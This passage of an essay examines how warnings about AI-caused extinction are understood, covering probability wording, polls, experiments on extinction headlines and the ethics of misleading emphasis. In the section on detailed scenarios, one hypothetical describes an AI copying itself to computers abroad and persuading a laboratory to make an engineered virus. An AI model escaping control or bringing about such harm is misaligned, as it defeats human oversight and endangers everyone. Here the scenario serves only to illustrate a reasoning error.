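Words for low probabilities can also mislead. Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues (2025), in *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*, asked people which sea level rise was "unlikely", and most chose one completely outside the range that the climate models projected. If Ruth added that extinction was "unlikely", some readers might conclude that she had almost ruled it out. Numbers may avoid part of this problem. Büchter, Fechtelpeter and colleagues (2014), in *Words or numbers?*, pooled trials of information about medicines and found that people who read about side effects in words thought them more likely than people who read the figures.

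However, a higher estimate doesn't always mean more alarm. *Interpretations of "can" and "will" in Consumer Communication About Risks and Benefits* (Filkuková and Teigen, 2012) found that people thought side effects that "can" happen were more frequent than a product's claimed benefits, but were less discouraged by warnings with "can" than by the corresponding statistics. So Ruth's "could" might make readers overestimate the risk and still worry them less than "10%" would.

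### When the outcome is terrible

The severity of an outcome also changes how people read probability words. Elke Weber and Denis Hilton showed in 1990 that the number people attach to a phrase such as "a slight chance" depends on the event, including how common and how serious it is. The effects of frequency and severity are hard to separate because the worst events tend to be rare, and people read the same phrase as a lower number when the event is rare. In 2011 Adam Harris and Adam Corner controlled for how common the outcomes were and found that people gave higher numbers for severe outcomes than for milder ones, which is called the severity effect.

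Tact may be part of the explanation. Teigen describes doctors who say a tumour is "possibly" malignant when they think it probably is, and who keep "probably" for cases where they are certain. Patients often recognise this and assume the probability is higher than the doctor's words imply. The worse the news, the more reason a doctor has to soften it, so patients take "possibly" to mean a higher probability when the diagnosis is cancer than when it is a cold.

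If tact is the main cause, the effect should depend on who is speaking. Readers have little reason to think a campaigner is softening the news. They have more reason to suspect this of an executive whose company is building the technology, especially if they believe Coxon's allegation that executives choose sensible-sounding phrases for the press. A reader might therefore take "there are some serious risks" from a chief executive as a worse sign than "everyone could die" from Ruth.

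The severity of an outcome can also affect how likely speakers say it is. *Severity influences categorical likelihood communications* (2024) reports two studies in which weather forecasters in Southeast Asia issued warnings that rated the likelihood and severity of bad weather separately. International guidelines treat the two as independent, but most of the forecasters let severity influence their likelihood ratings, and those who expected a worse impact tended to rate it as more likely. The effect varied between countries, perhaps because some forecasters weren't answering in their first language.

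A listener who knows that people use stronger words for worse outcomes should discount what they say. Patt and Schrag (2003), in *Using Specific Language to Describe Risk and Probability*, described a problem this creates for climate reports that give each probability word a fixed meaning. Readers who expect scientists to exaggerate in this way may adjust for an exaggeration that isn't there, and so underestimate the worst risks. A reader who thinks all campaigners exaggerate could discount what Ruth says in the same way and infer a probability below 10%.

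None of this research tested outcomes nearly as severe as extinction. Human extinction has also never happened, which should lower a reader's estimate, as rarity does for other events. The severity effect gives some reason to expect readers to overestimate Ruth's credence, but it would be a mistake to assume that the effect keeps growing as the outcome gets worse.

### Detailed scenarios

Ruth spends most of her article on how extinction might happen, which can make it seem more likely to readers even if they infer nothing about what she believes. During the 1976 American presidential campaign, the psychologist John Carroll asked some people to imagine Jimmy Carter winning and others to imagine Gerald Ford winning. Each group then thought the victory it had imagined was more likely than the other group did. Imagining an event makes it come to mind more easily, and people tend to treat that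 ease as a sign that the event is likely.

Detail can make an event seem more likely even when it should make it seem less likely. In 1983 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of students to estimate the probability of a flood somewhere in North America that year that would drown more than a thousand people. They asked another group about an earthquake in California that would cause such a flood. The second event can't be more probable, because every flood that fits it also fits the first description. Yet the average estimates were 2.2% for the flood and 3.1% for the earthquake and flood.

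Stories about AI often have this form. Suppose Ruth describes a company that lets its AI systems take over its research, and one of those systems copies itself to computers abroad and persuades a laboratory to make an engineered virus. Each step makes the story easier to follow but less likely to be exactly what happens. Her 10% covers every route to extinction, and her credence in this one might be a tiny fraction of 1%.

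Readers can be right to raise their estimate after reading the story. Someone who thought extinction unlikely because they couldn't think of any way for software to kill people should think it more likely once they learn of a plausible one. But it is a mistake to think the detailed story more probable than the general claim.

Describing a scenario can also make it seem less likely. In 1985 Steven Sherman and his colleagues asked people to imagine catching a disease. Imagining it made the disease seem more likely when the symptoms were familiar, such as headaches and muscle aches, but less likely when they were hard to picture, such as an inflamed liver. Most people have never seen anything resembling an AI takeover, and if Ruth's account of one is hard to picture, her readers may finish it less worried than when they started.

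### A listener's calculation

How much a reader should infer from emphasis depends on why he thinks speakers choose their headlines. The invented numbers below show how large the difference can be.

Suppose a listener, Sam, thinks Ruth's credence in extinction is equally likely to be 10% or 70%. Before he sees her article, his estimate of her credence is the average, 40%. Then he sees that she has put extinction in the headline.

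Sam might believe that speakers emphasise what they expect. Say he thinks Ruth would choose that headline with probability 0.9 if her credence were 70%, but only 0.1 if it were 10%. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence:

probability that her credence is 70% = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9

estimate of her credence = 0.9 × 70% + 0.1 × 10% = 64%

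The headline raised Sam's estimate from 40% to 64%, but the true figure is 10%. He reasoned correctly from a false belief about how Ruth chooses headlines.

Now suppose Sam knows that Ruth emphasises whatever has a large expected loss. A 10% chance of extinction meets that standard as easily as a 70% chance, so the probability of the headline is 0.9 either way. The calculation then gives (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.5, and his estimate stays at 40% because he can't infer from the headline which of the two numbers she has in mind.

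If Ruth states her 10% and Sam believes her, that settles it, whatever he thinks about headlines.

Most readers will be somewhere between these extremes. If Sam thinks Ruth is equally likely to follow either rule, the probability of the headline is 0.5 if her credence is 10% and 0.9 if it is 70%, and his estimate rises to about 49%. People who have followed arguments about AI for years may well know that many advocates reason from expected loss. Someone who first encountered the subject in September 2026 had no particular reason to assume this.

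Even someone who knows the rule can learn something from a headline. Suppose Sam had also thought Ruth's credence might be practically zero, and had considered the three options equally likely. His starting estimate would be about 27%. A person who puts the risk at practically zero wouldn't write the article, so the headline rules out that option and raises his estimate to 40%. A sincere speaker's emphasis is good evidence that she takes the danger seriously, but poor evidence of whether she thinks it will probably happen.

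Sam's belief about Ruth's credence is separate from his own credence that AI will cause extinction. He might start at 5% and, because she knows more than he does, move a fifth of the way towards her credence. If he thinks hers is 64%, he ends up at about 17%. If he thinks it is 40%, he ends up at 12%, and if she tells him it is 10%, he ends up at 6%. Someone who badly misjudges Ruth's credence can still end up well below one half, so a survey in which few people expect extinction wouldn't show that they had understood her.

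### Knowing the number and ignoring it

Stating the 10% corrects Sam's belief about Ruth, but it may not change how he reacts. In 2001 Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee asked people how much they would pay to avoid a possible $20 penalty in an imagined experiment. The median answer was $1 when the chance of the penalty was 1% and $18 when it was 99%. For others, who imagined a short, painful but harmless electric shock instead, the medians were $7 and $10. They knew the odds, but the thought of the shock affected their answers much more than its likelihood did.

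The legal scholar Cass Sunstein named this probability neglect. He argued that when an outcome arouses strong feelings, people focus on how bad it is and hardly consider how likely it is. This differs from overestimating the probability. Someone who thinks the risk is 70% when Ruth meant 10% has a false belief, and telling him the right number will correct it. A frightened reader may report Ruth's 10% accurately and still want the same response he would have wanted at 1% or 50%. To tell the two apart, a researcher can ask people for the number, or give different people different numbers and see whether their reactions differ.

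Wording can also change people's decisions without changing the number they have in mind. In an experiment that Teigen describes, participants advised a woman on whether to try a new and controversial migraine treatment. Nearly everyone recommended it after reading that there was "some possibility" it would help, but only a third did after reading that this was "quite uncertain", although people take both phrases to mean a chance of about 30% to 35%. Of those given only a number, 58% recommended it. Ruth's emphasis on extinction rather than survival might similarly win support for a policy without giving anyone a false idea of the odds.

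People can give the same answer at different probabilities without neglecting the odds. Someone who thinks even a 1% chance of extinction justifies a treaty can reasonably say the same at 10%. Neglect is easier to identify when the question is how much to give up, since someone who would give up as much to remove a 1% risk as a 50% one is ignoring the odds.

It's unclear how strongly this applies to extinction. Most people have a good idea of what an electric shock feels like, but the death of eight billion people is so remote from ordinary experience that many readers may feel little about it. Those readers could neglect the probability in the other direction, dismissing a 10% chance as readily as a 0.01% one.

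## What studies and polls show about AI extinction messages

Some researchers have tested warnings about AI directly, and pollsters have asked thousands of Americans about the danger. Their results give a fair idea of whether extinction messages worry people, but much less of an idea of whether the messages mislead, because hardly anyone has asked listeners what they think the speaker believes.

### Headlines about extinction

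*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) is the largest study. It reports three online experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Some participants read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as an existential threat. Others read headlines about its present harms, such as bias and misinformation, or about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so the three sets would differ in content but not in tone.

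Hoes and Gilardi tested the common complaint that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI already does, and found no consistent sign of this. In February, the extinction headlines slightly raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause present harms. In May, the headlines lowered people's ratings of how much those harms would matter by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, but this narrowly missed statistical significance after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. They needed the correction because they had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and three or four of those would pass the usual 5% test by luck even if the headlines had no effect. There was no such drop in the larger June experiment.

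People rated present harms as likelier than existential ones, even just after reading about extinction. Hoes concluded in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that discussing long-term risks doesn't automatically take attention away from present problems. That seems right for individual readers. But the complaint is also about research money, news space and lawmakers' time, which the experiments didn't measure and which are limited in a way that concern isn't.

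More important for Ruth, the extinction headlines did make people more concerned about extinction. They raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and 0.25 in June, about the same as one reader in four moving up a point. On a ten-point version of the question in June, the rise was 0.31, a smaller share of the scale. That rise was no longer significant after the correction.

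The capability question also mixed capability with likelihood. It asked how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" each harm, so someone who thinks AI could kill everyone but almost certainly won't might still give a high rating. Hoes and Gilardi noticed the problem after the February experiment and added separate questions about impact and about the likelihood of each outcome within ten years. The main text reports that extinction headlines produced no clear change in the perceived likelihood of present harms, but it doesn't report their effect on the perceived likelihood of extinction.

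Even a clear effect on that question would be hard to apply to Ruth, because a rating of 6 out of 10 doesn't correspond to any particular probability. Readers might have started far below her 10% and moved towards it, or started above it and moved further away.

### A talk at Harvard

At the Harvard event on 11 March 2026, Soares spoke for about 13 minutes on the argument of his and Yudkowsky's book. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, such as that AI trained on human writing might understand human values better than earlier kinds of AI. Audience questions took another 13 minutes. Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience before and after the event, with answers given as percentages, and reported the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*.

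About 180 people attended, and 89 answered both surveys. They estimated the chance of AI causing extinction or severe disempowerment by choosing one of seven ranges, such as 40–60%. The mean, calculated from the middle of each range, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Fifty-four people didn't change their answer, 29 chose a higher range, and six chose a lower one.

The effect depended on how much people said they had already heard about the subject:

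| Prior familiarity | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Newcomers probably moved the most because the arguments were new to them. The fall among self-described experts is based on only two people. Respondents reported their familiarity only after the event, so those surprised by the talk might have underestimated how much they knew beforehand.

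The study had no control group, so it can't show how much of the rise came from the arguments. Some people may have given a higher number because they had just spent an hour hearing that this was the right answer, although the survey was anonymous. Another 40 people answered only the first survey. If those who disliked the talk were more likely to skip the second, the result overstates the talk's effect. The audience had chosen to attend an event about human extinction and was already alarmed. The speaker was also one of the study's two authors.

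Respondents were asked to assume that AI companies would carry on largely without outside interference. Someone who expects governments to step in could answer 70% and still think a catastrophe unlikely overall.

Even with a control group and a random audience, this experiment wouldn't show whether Ruth misleads anyone. Soares thinks extinction is the most likely outcome, so listeners who concluded that he expects it understood him correctly. Someone who puts the chance at 10%, as Ruth does, could give much the same talk and might change her listeners' views just as much, but nobody has tested this.

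### Which messages people prefer

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that extinction is a poor choice of warning for getting people to act. They work for two organisations focused on AI risk, the Seismic Foundation and the Centre for Future Generations, and for Blue State, a campaign agency.

An October 2025 survey showed 1,063 Americans 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages. Jobs did best overall, followed by children, and existential risk came last. It was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, though it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

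People had to choose between messages, so they couldn't rate everything highly. But this method only ranks the messages against one another. The extinction messages could have come last even if they were all persuasive, and the job messages could have come first without persuading anyone to act. Picking a message in a survey also requires no commitment. In focus groups, people cared a great deal about their jobs but rarely saw the threat to them as a political matter, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. The job messages may therefore produce less political action than their scores suggest.

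Three messages are also very few to represent a theme. One badly received mental health message, about AI being a good therapist until it made the speaker doubt what was real, lowered that theme's average. People picked the other two mental health messages as best about as often as worst. Better extinction messages might have done better too, although Trippenbach and colleagues found that the theme mattered more than how a message presented it.

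They offer three psychological reasons for the poor result: people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and struggle to engage with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. Extinction headlines did raise concern in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, so the first reason is probably not strong enough to make most people reject the message. The third fits both studies better, because people can accept that a danger is real and still find the threat to their job more compelling.

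ControlAI, a campaign group based in London, reports more success with extinction messages. In May 2025, it said it had briefed more than 70 British lawmakers on the danger since late 2024. By December 2025, it said more than 100 parliamentarians supported its call for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems.

Public support from a lawmaker is a real action, so in one respect it is better evidence than a choice between messages in a survey. But ControlAI chose what to report, and lawmakers who agree to a meeting may already be sympathetic. Nobody knows how many would have supported the same rules after a briefing about jobs or children. A private meeting also lets a lawmaker ask how likely extinction is, which someone scrolling past a headline can't do. The two results don't really conflict, since a message that fails as a slogan can still work as the subject of a long conversation.

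### What the polls measure

Several polls in 2026 asked Americans about AI and human survival. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters from 29 May to 3 June. Politico polled 2,064 adults online from 13 to 15 September, while warnings from AI company staff were in the news, and The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) lists the answers. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) came out on 30 September. Ipsos surveyed 2,545 adults from 9 to 13 October for ABC News and the Washington Post, and The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports the results.

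| Poll | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Politico, in The Blaze | AI will almost certainly destroy humanity | 17% |
| The Argument | Extinction because of AI is likely | 27% |
| ABC News and Washington Post, in The Pulse of NH | There is a high risk of human extinction | 33% |
| Politico, in The Blaze | The risk is at least significant | 37% |
| Politico, in The Blaze | The risk is at least moderate | 63% |
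| Quinnipiac University Poll | Very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% |

The share of worried Americans thus ranges from about a sixth to three quarters, and much of the difference probably comes from the wording. Ruth, for example, wouldn't be among the 27% because she doesn't think extinction is likely, but she is concerned, so she would be among the 73%. She might call a 10% risk moderate or significant, and she might well call it high because the outcome is so bad. Most of these questions can't separate people who share her estimate from people who think extinction will probably happen.

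Reports of the polls can add to the confusion. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* quotes Politico's summary that 63% of Americans say AI "could" destroy humanity. The summary is fair, but more than a third of those people chose only "moderate risk". Because of the extremity effect, a reader may take "could" to mean "fairly likely" and conclude that most Americans expect AI to destroy humanity.

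Comparing polls over time is risky for the same reason. The rise from 27% in June to 33% in October could reflect the September warnings, the change from "likely" to "high risk", or the change from registered voters to all adults. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern rose from 42% to 61% among liberals between 2023 and 2026, but barely changed among conservatives, from 45% to 44%. If warnings are part of the reason, they seem to have affected the two groups very differently. President Trump's description of the warnings as a hoax may matter here. AI also changed a great deal over that period, so the figures can't show how much of the rise among liberals came from what people said about it.

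Komsomolskaya Pravda's *Большинство россиян назвали реальной угрозу потери контроля над ИИ* (2026) reports that 59% of 1,800 Russians surveyed online in early November called fears of losing control of AI definitely or somewhat justified. Respondents could think the fear justified without expecting it to come true, and losing control of AI wouldn't necessarily kill anyone.

Politico's poll came closest to asking what speakers believe. Cumhuriyet's *ABD'liler yapay zekanın günün birinde insanlığı yok edebileceğini düşünüyor* reports that about half of respondents thought AI executives sincerely believe their warnings that the technology could eventually destroy humanity, while 26% called the warnings a marketing strategy. This is useful evidence about trust, but an executive could sincerely give this warning while putting the chance of extinction at 10% or at 90%, so respondents who agreed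 that the executives were sincere might have disagreed about how likely the executives think extinction is.

### Why belief and action come apart

Only 6% of voters in The Argument's poll named AI as one of their two most important issues. More than nine in ten of those who thought extinction likely, or a quarter of all voters, left AI out of their top two. Lakshya Jain, who directs the magazine's political data, and his colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs argue that the danger stays theoretical to voters until they see AI affecting their own lives. Jain compares this to abortion, where polls didn't show how badly the end of *Roe v. Wade* would hurt Republicans until it happened.

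That is plausible, but "don't care" in the headline goes too far. Naming two issues means leaving out all the others, and someone who can't pay the rent may put prices first while still wanting strict rules for AI. Leaving AI out would also be reasonable if no candidate offered a plan that might help, or if extinction seemed likely only centuries from now.

Some answers may not reflect settled beliefs. In a YouGov poll of 1,770 Americans in October 2025, most said AI was likely to destroy humanity, and 61% said it was likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence, according to Android Central's *poll shows most americans think ai will destroy humanity one day* (2025). At least a tenth must have said both. Both could be true, for instance if people use fairly stupid AI to make terrible weapons, but some respondents had probably never considered the two questions together.

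People also support action against outcomes they don't expect. In Politico's poll, 48% wanted to pause AI development, but only 37% thought the risk of AI destroying humanity was significant or almost certain. So at least 11% of respondents wanted a pause without rating the risk that highly, perhaps because they worried about other harms. The Harvard survey is a better example because both questions covered extinction. Before the talk, 93% of respondents agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, while 57% put the risk of extinction or disempowerment at 40% or more, so at least 36% agreed while putting the risk below 40%.

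Ruth may therefore not need her readers to overestimate the risk. Many people seem willing to accept that an unlikely catastrophe deserves attention, although agreeing with a statement is easy and the Harvard audience was unusually interested. The results are less encouraging if she wants to change how people vote, since most people who think extinction is likely still don't put AI among their top issues.

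### The missing experiment

None of these studies varied both how much a message emphasised extinction and whether it gave the speaker's credence, and then asked readers what the speaker believed. An experiment could do this with four versions of Ruth's article. Two would put extinction in the headline and the opening, and two would put the same material near the end, under a headline about AI risks in general. In each pair, only one version would state her 10% credence.

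Each reader would see one version, chosen at random, and answer "What chance does the writer think there is that AI will cause human extinction?" with a number from 0 to 100. The researchers would then ask for the reader's own estimate and how much the reader would give up to reduce the risk.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that readers who don't see Ruth's 10% estimate guess 45% when extinction is in the headline and 30% when it is near the end. The headline then adds 15 points to a guess that was already too high. If they guess 30% in both cases, they still misjudge Ruth's view, but her emphasis isn't the cause. If readers who do see the 10% answer close to 10% wherever extinction appears, disclosure fixes the problem. Their answers about what they would give up would show whether disclosure also loses Ruth support, which is probably what most campaigners fear.

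Further versions could state 1% or 50%, to test whether readers who know the number neglect it when deciding how much to give up.

The experiment needn't be very large. If readers' guesses have a standard deviation of 30 points and disclosure shrinks the headline's effect by five points, a study of about 4,500 people would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Hoes and Gilardi recruited more than twice as many.

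## When emphasis on an unlikely outcome misleads

Ruth could reply that she wrote nothing false, so if readers overestimate how likely she thinks extinction is, the mistake is theirs. Philosophers disagree about how good that excuse is.

### Lying and misleading

Jennifer Saul, a philosopher of language at the University of Waterloo, wrote a book on the difference between lying and misleading. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Lying, Misleading, and What is Said* explains that, on her definition, a person lies if she says something she believes to be false while openly or implicitly guaranteeing that it is true. Metaphor, irony, hyperbole and slips of the tongue don't count. One of her examples of misleading without lying is Bill Clinton's statement about Monica Lewinsky, "There is no improper relationship." The relationship had ended months earlier, so the present tense made the sentence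 true, but many people took him to mean that there had never been one.

Many people think misleading is less bad than lying. One argument for this, which the philosopher Jonathan Adler found in Kant, is that a misled listener shares the responsibility because he drew the conclusion himself. Saul replies that a man who walks through a dangerous area with a bulging wallet on show helps to cause his own mugging, but the mugger is just as guilty as if he had robbed someone careful. In *Just go ahead and lie* (2012) she concludes that, outside a few special situations, someone who has decided to deceive gains nothing morally by choosing true words. The reviewer of her book objects that the comparison is unfair, because a misled listener has to form the false belief, while a mugging victim needn't do anything.

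Others disagree about whether lying or misleading is worse. According to *Better Lie*, misleading is usually worse, because it exploits the listener's willingness to work out what the speaker means, which takes more trust than accepting her literal words. Webber (2023) argues that lying does more damage to a speaker's credibility. Someone who has only misled people can still be committed to saying nothing false, so a suspicious listener can ask her directly what she believes. A reader who felt misled by Ruth's article could ask how likely she thinks extinction is and believe her answer. If she had falsely claimed 70%, he would have no reason to believe her next estimate.

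Ruth cannot defend her article on any of these views just by pointing out that every sentence in it is true. Barber (2019), in *Lying, Misleading, and Dishonesty*, thinks the dispute has distracted philosophers from dishonest speech in general, which can be wrong without being a lie.

People can also mislead others without meaning to. Saul (2021), in *Lying, Misleading, and Negligent Falsehood*, imagines a health official who truthfully announces that confirmed COVID-19 rates are falling. He knows there is a shortage of tests, but doesn't consider that people who don't know about it will misunderstand him. Saul calls this negligent misleading. If the official explains the shortage and somebody cuts the explanation out of a video of the announcement, he has taken due care and others have misused his words.

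Even then, Saul thinks, experts should sometimes step in. In 2006 Walter Mebane, an expert on election statistics, wrote that a test for fraud using Benford's law was worth taking seriously. The law describes a pattern in the digits of certain sets of numbers. After the 2020 American election, conspiracy theorists applied it to the first digits of precinct vote counts, where it doesn't work. Within days of the election Mebane published a paper explaining their mistake.

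Ruth's article could fit any of Saul's descriptions. If she left out the 10% hoping readers would assume a higher number, she misled them deliberately. If she never thought about it, she may have been negligent. If her editor cut the number, the editor is more to blame than she is.

### Deceiving people with true statements

Psychologists call it "paltering" when someone deliberately uses true statements to create a false impression. *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) studied it in negotiations, where its effect could be measured in money.

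In one experiment, 80 students each played the owner of some land and negotiated with a buyer who was secretly working for the researchers. The land was worth far more for commercial development than for housing, and the buyer planned to develop it commercially. When the students asked about the buyer's plans, some buyers told the truth and some lied. Others paltered, giving true but misleading answers such as "We have only ever developed residential property before." Afterwards the students learned what the buyer had really planned.

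| Buyer's answer | Sellers who expected commercial development | Lowest price sellers would accept (average) | Buyer's honesty, rated out of 7 after the truth came out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 92% | $53.6 million | 6.0 |
| Paltering | 8% | $46.5 million | 3.0 |
| Lie | 3% | $45.2 million | 2.3 |

Paltering worked almost as well as lying and did similar damage to the buyer's reputation. The differences between the last two rows were not statistically significant, but the study had so few participants that it could easily have missed a modest difference. The study therefore gives Webber's view little support but doesn't refute it.

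People who palter judge themselves less harshly than their victims do. In an online version with 98 pairs, buyers told to palter rated their own honesty at 5.0 out of 7, while the sellers, once they knew the truth, rated it at 2.8. A fifth of the buyers told to answer honestly paltered anyway. In another experiment, people imagined selling a car with engine trouble by mentioning only how well it drove. They rated their own ethics at 2.7 out of 7 if the buyer had asked about the engine, and 3.4 if they had volunteered the remark. This suggests that saying "AI could kill everyone" is worse in answer to "How likely is it?" than in a headline.

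One of the researchers, Francesca Gino, later lost her tenure at Harvard after the university found that she had committed research misconduct in other papers, which she denies. In Many Co-Authors' *Living #49*, part of a project tracing who collected the data in her papers, three of her co-authors said she had no role in collecting data for these experiments. They said she did have a role in a pilot survey of 184 executives, so its finding that 52% reported paltering in at least some of their negotiations deserves more caution.

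These buyers also wanted to deceive someone for profit, whereas Ruth may be trying to inform people. The experiments show that true words can deceive people about as effectively as a lie, and that speakers are poor judges of how this looks to the people they deceive. They don't show that headlines about extinction deceive people.

### Schneider's double ethical bind

Stephen Schneider, a climate scientist at Stanford University, described a problem close to Ruth's in a 1989 interview with Discover magazine. Opponents quoted part of his answer for years as proof that he favoured exaggeration, and in 1996 he published the full answer.

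He said that scientists in effect promise to tell "the truth, the whole truth, and nothing but", which means including every doubt and caveat. But they are also human beings, and like most people they want to make the world better, in this case by reducing the risk of disastrous climate change. That requires broad public support, which requires a lot of media coverage. So, he said, scientists have to offer frightening scenarios and simple, dramatic statements, and "make little mention of any doubts we might have". He called this a "double ethical bind" that no formula could solve. Each scientist has to decide on the right balance "between being effective and being honest", and he added, "I hope that means being both."

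Julian Simon, an economist who thought environmental fears were overblown, quoted part of this in the newsletter of the American Physical Society in March 1996. His version included a sentence Schneider never said, "Scientists should consider stretching the truth". Simon told the editor about the error after the issue had gone to print, but Schneider complained that even the corrected quotation was out of context. ClimateSight, a blog about climate science, describes another version, from a Detroit News editorial, that dropped the phrase "double ethical bind" and the final sentence. That version contained only Schneider's words, but it still misled people about what he thought.

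Several of the blog's readers thought the full quotation was hardly better. They have a point, because he did say that scientists "have to" play down their doubts, and he hoped they could be both honest and effective without saying how. His 1996 reply is more helpful. He said he had been attacking the soundbite culture that creates the bind, and he rejected the idea that the ends justify the means. He suggested that scientists find metaphors that convey both urgency and uncertainty, and that they write at several lengths, from editorials to books, so that anyone who wants the caveats can find them. He also urged scientists to tell audiences that what can happen and how likely it is are scientific questions, while what to do about it is a choice about values.

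Ruth could easily use the metaphor remedy, by comparing AI to Russian roulette with one bullet in ten chambers. Writing at several lengths would help her less, since few people who see the headline will read further. Her bind is also less severe than Schneider's, because her most important caveat is only three words long, "one in ten", while the caveats to a climate projection can fill pages.

### A test for misleading emphasis

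Three questions help to decide whether a speaker is at fault:

1. What would a reasonable listener conclude about her credence?
2. Could she have foreseen this?
3. Would it have been cheap to correct?

A speaker misleads people if a reasonable listener would come away with a badly wrong idea of how likely she thinks the outcome is. She is at fault if she could have foreseen this and easily prevented it.

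"Reasonable" excludes listeners who treat any mention of extinction as a prediction. The error also has to be large enough to matter. If Ruth's credence is 10%, someone who thinks it is 15% will probably respond to her much as he would if he knew the true figure, but someone who thinks it is 64% might respond very differently. It also matters how easily the speaker could correct the error, because no one can prevent every misunderstanding, particularly in an eight-second clip. But a speaker who foresees the misunderstanding and welcomes it is misleading people deliberately, and a lack of space does little to excuse that.

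Nobody has run an experiment to find out what readers conclude about Ruth, so applying the test takes some judgement. Suppose she keeps her 10% estimate and chooses among four messages.

If someone who thinks extinction unlikely says "AI will kill us all", listeners will think she expects it. Since she thinks the claim is probably false, she is lying on Saul's definition, unless she is obviously exaggerating for effect. She might answer that she meant "unless we stop it". Suppose she gives an 80% chance that governments will stop the dangerous work and a 50% chance of extinction if they don't, which makes 10% overall (0.2 × 0.5). Even then, "AI will kill us all unless we stop it" expresses far more confidence than her 50%.

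"AI could kill us all" is true, and people ordinarily talk about danger this way. But because of the extremity effect, listeners may take it to mean that extinction is fairly likely, and a speaker who knows about the effect can foresee this. In conversation the fault is small, because a listener can ask what the speaker means. It is more serious if the listener has already asked how likely extinction is and the speaker will only say "it could happen".

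Suppose instead that Ruth publishes only extinction scenarios and never gives a number. Of the three messages without a number, this one is the hardest to judge. A reader who has seen ten detailed accounts of how everyone dies, and none of how people survive, has good reason to think she expects the worst. She could easily foresee this and prevent it with one sentence in each piece. Readers have less reason to conclude this if they know that extinction is her speciality, just as passengers know that cabin crew explain the life jackets on every flight. But Ruth can use this defence only if she tells readers that she studies the worst case and doesn't expect it.

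The last option is to say "one chance in ten, and that is too high". Listeners who believe her learn both her credence and her opinion of it. They can accept the number and reject the opinion, which is the separation Schneider wanted. Some will still be so frightened that they ignore the odds, but she hasn't misled them about what she thinks.

### Warnings and predictions

Ruth's best defence is that she was giving a warning. Someone who predicts something claims that it will happen, or probably will, whereas someone who warns of it claims only that the risk is high enough to merit action. A "Danger of avalanche" sign isn't wrong on days without an avalanche, and some of the best warnings prevent what they warn about. On this view, readers should conclude from her headline that she thinks the risk merits action, which she does. If they also conclude that she expects extinction, they have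 mistaken her warning for a prediction.

This is a good defence, and it explains why a speaker who puts the chance of extinction at 10% can say "AI could kill everyone" in good faith. However, it depends on the audience recognising the statement as a warning. Skiers learn what avalanche signs mean, but newspaper readers have no similar convention for AI. They see Ruth's headline alongside statements from people such as Soares, who think extinction is the most likely outcome, and they can't tell the two kinds of speaker apart by their wording because both use "could".

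How much action the risk merits also depends on how likely it is. A doctor who tells a patient to have a lump checked because it could be cancer needn't give the odds, since a check is worthwhile even if they are low. But if she recommends removing an organ, the patient needs to know whether the chance of cancer is 5% or 80%. Similarly, an extinction warning without a number is enough to support more safety research or a requirement to report accidents, but not a decades-long ban on advanced AI, because the public would be giving up a great deal without being able to judge whether the risk justified it.

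A speaker also can't keep relying on this defence once journalists and readers have repeatedly mistaken her warnings for predictions, because she can then foresee that they will do it again.

### Do the stakes justify exaggeration?

Some people might accept that Ruth's article misleads but say she should publish it anyway. Suppose she thinks implying a 50% chance of extinction would lower the risk by 0.001 percentage points more than giving the true 10%. With 8.2 billion people alive, that would save 82,000 lives in expectation. Most people would lie to save one life, so publishing one misleading article seems easy to justify.

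The argument has some force, because refusing to tell a single lie would be hard to defend if the lie were certain to prevent extinction and the truth were certain to fail. But Ruth has to compare exaggerating with giving an honest warning, rather than with saying nothing, and an honest warning may achieve most of the same good. In the Harvard survey, many people who put the risk below 40% already wanted to make reducing it a global priority. Her figure of 0.001 points is a guess about the extra benefit of exaggerating, and the true figure could be zero or negative.

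It could be less than zero because people might discover the exaggeration. Suppose exaggerating lowers the risk by 0.001 points if nobody discovers it, but raises the risk by 0.003 points if somebody does, because the public then ignores later warnings. Ruth breaks even if the chance of discovery is 25%, since 0.75 × 0.001 equals 0.25 × 0.003. Above that, exaggerating makes extinction more likely. If she has already given her 10% estimate in an interview, anyone can expose her by searching for it. How much false alarms reduce trust is an empirical question, but the people in the land negotiations forgave very little.

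Ruth may also be mistaken about the risk or the remedy. If she gives her real estimate and her reasons, other people can find her mistakes. Inflating the estimate makes them harder to find in the case where they would do the most harm.

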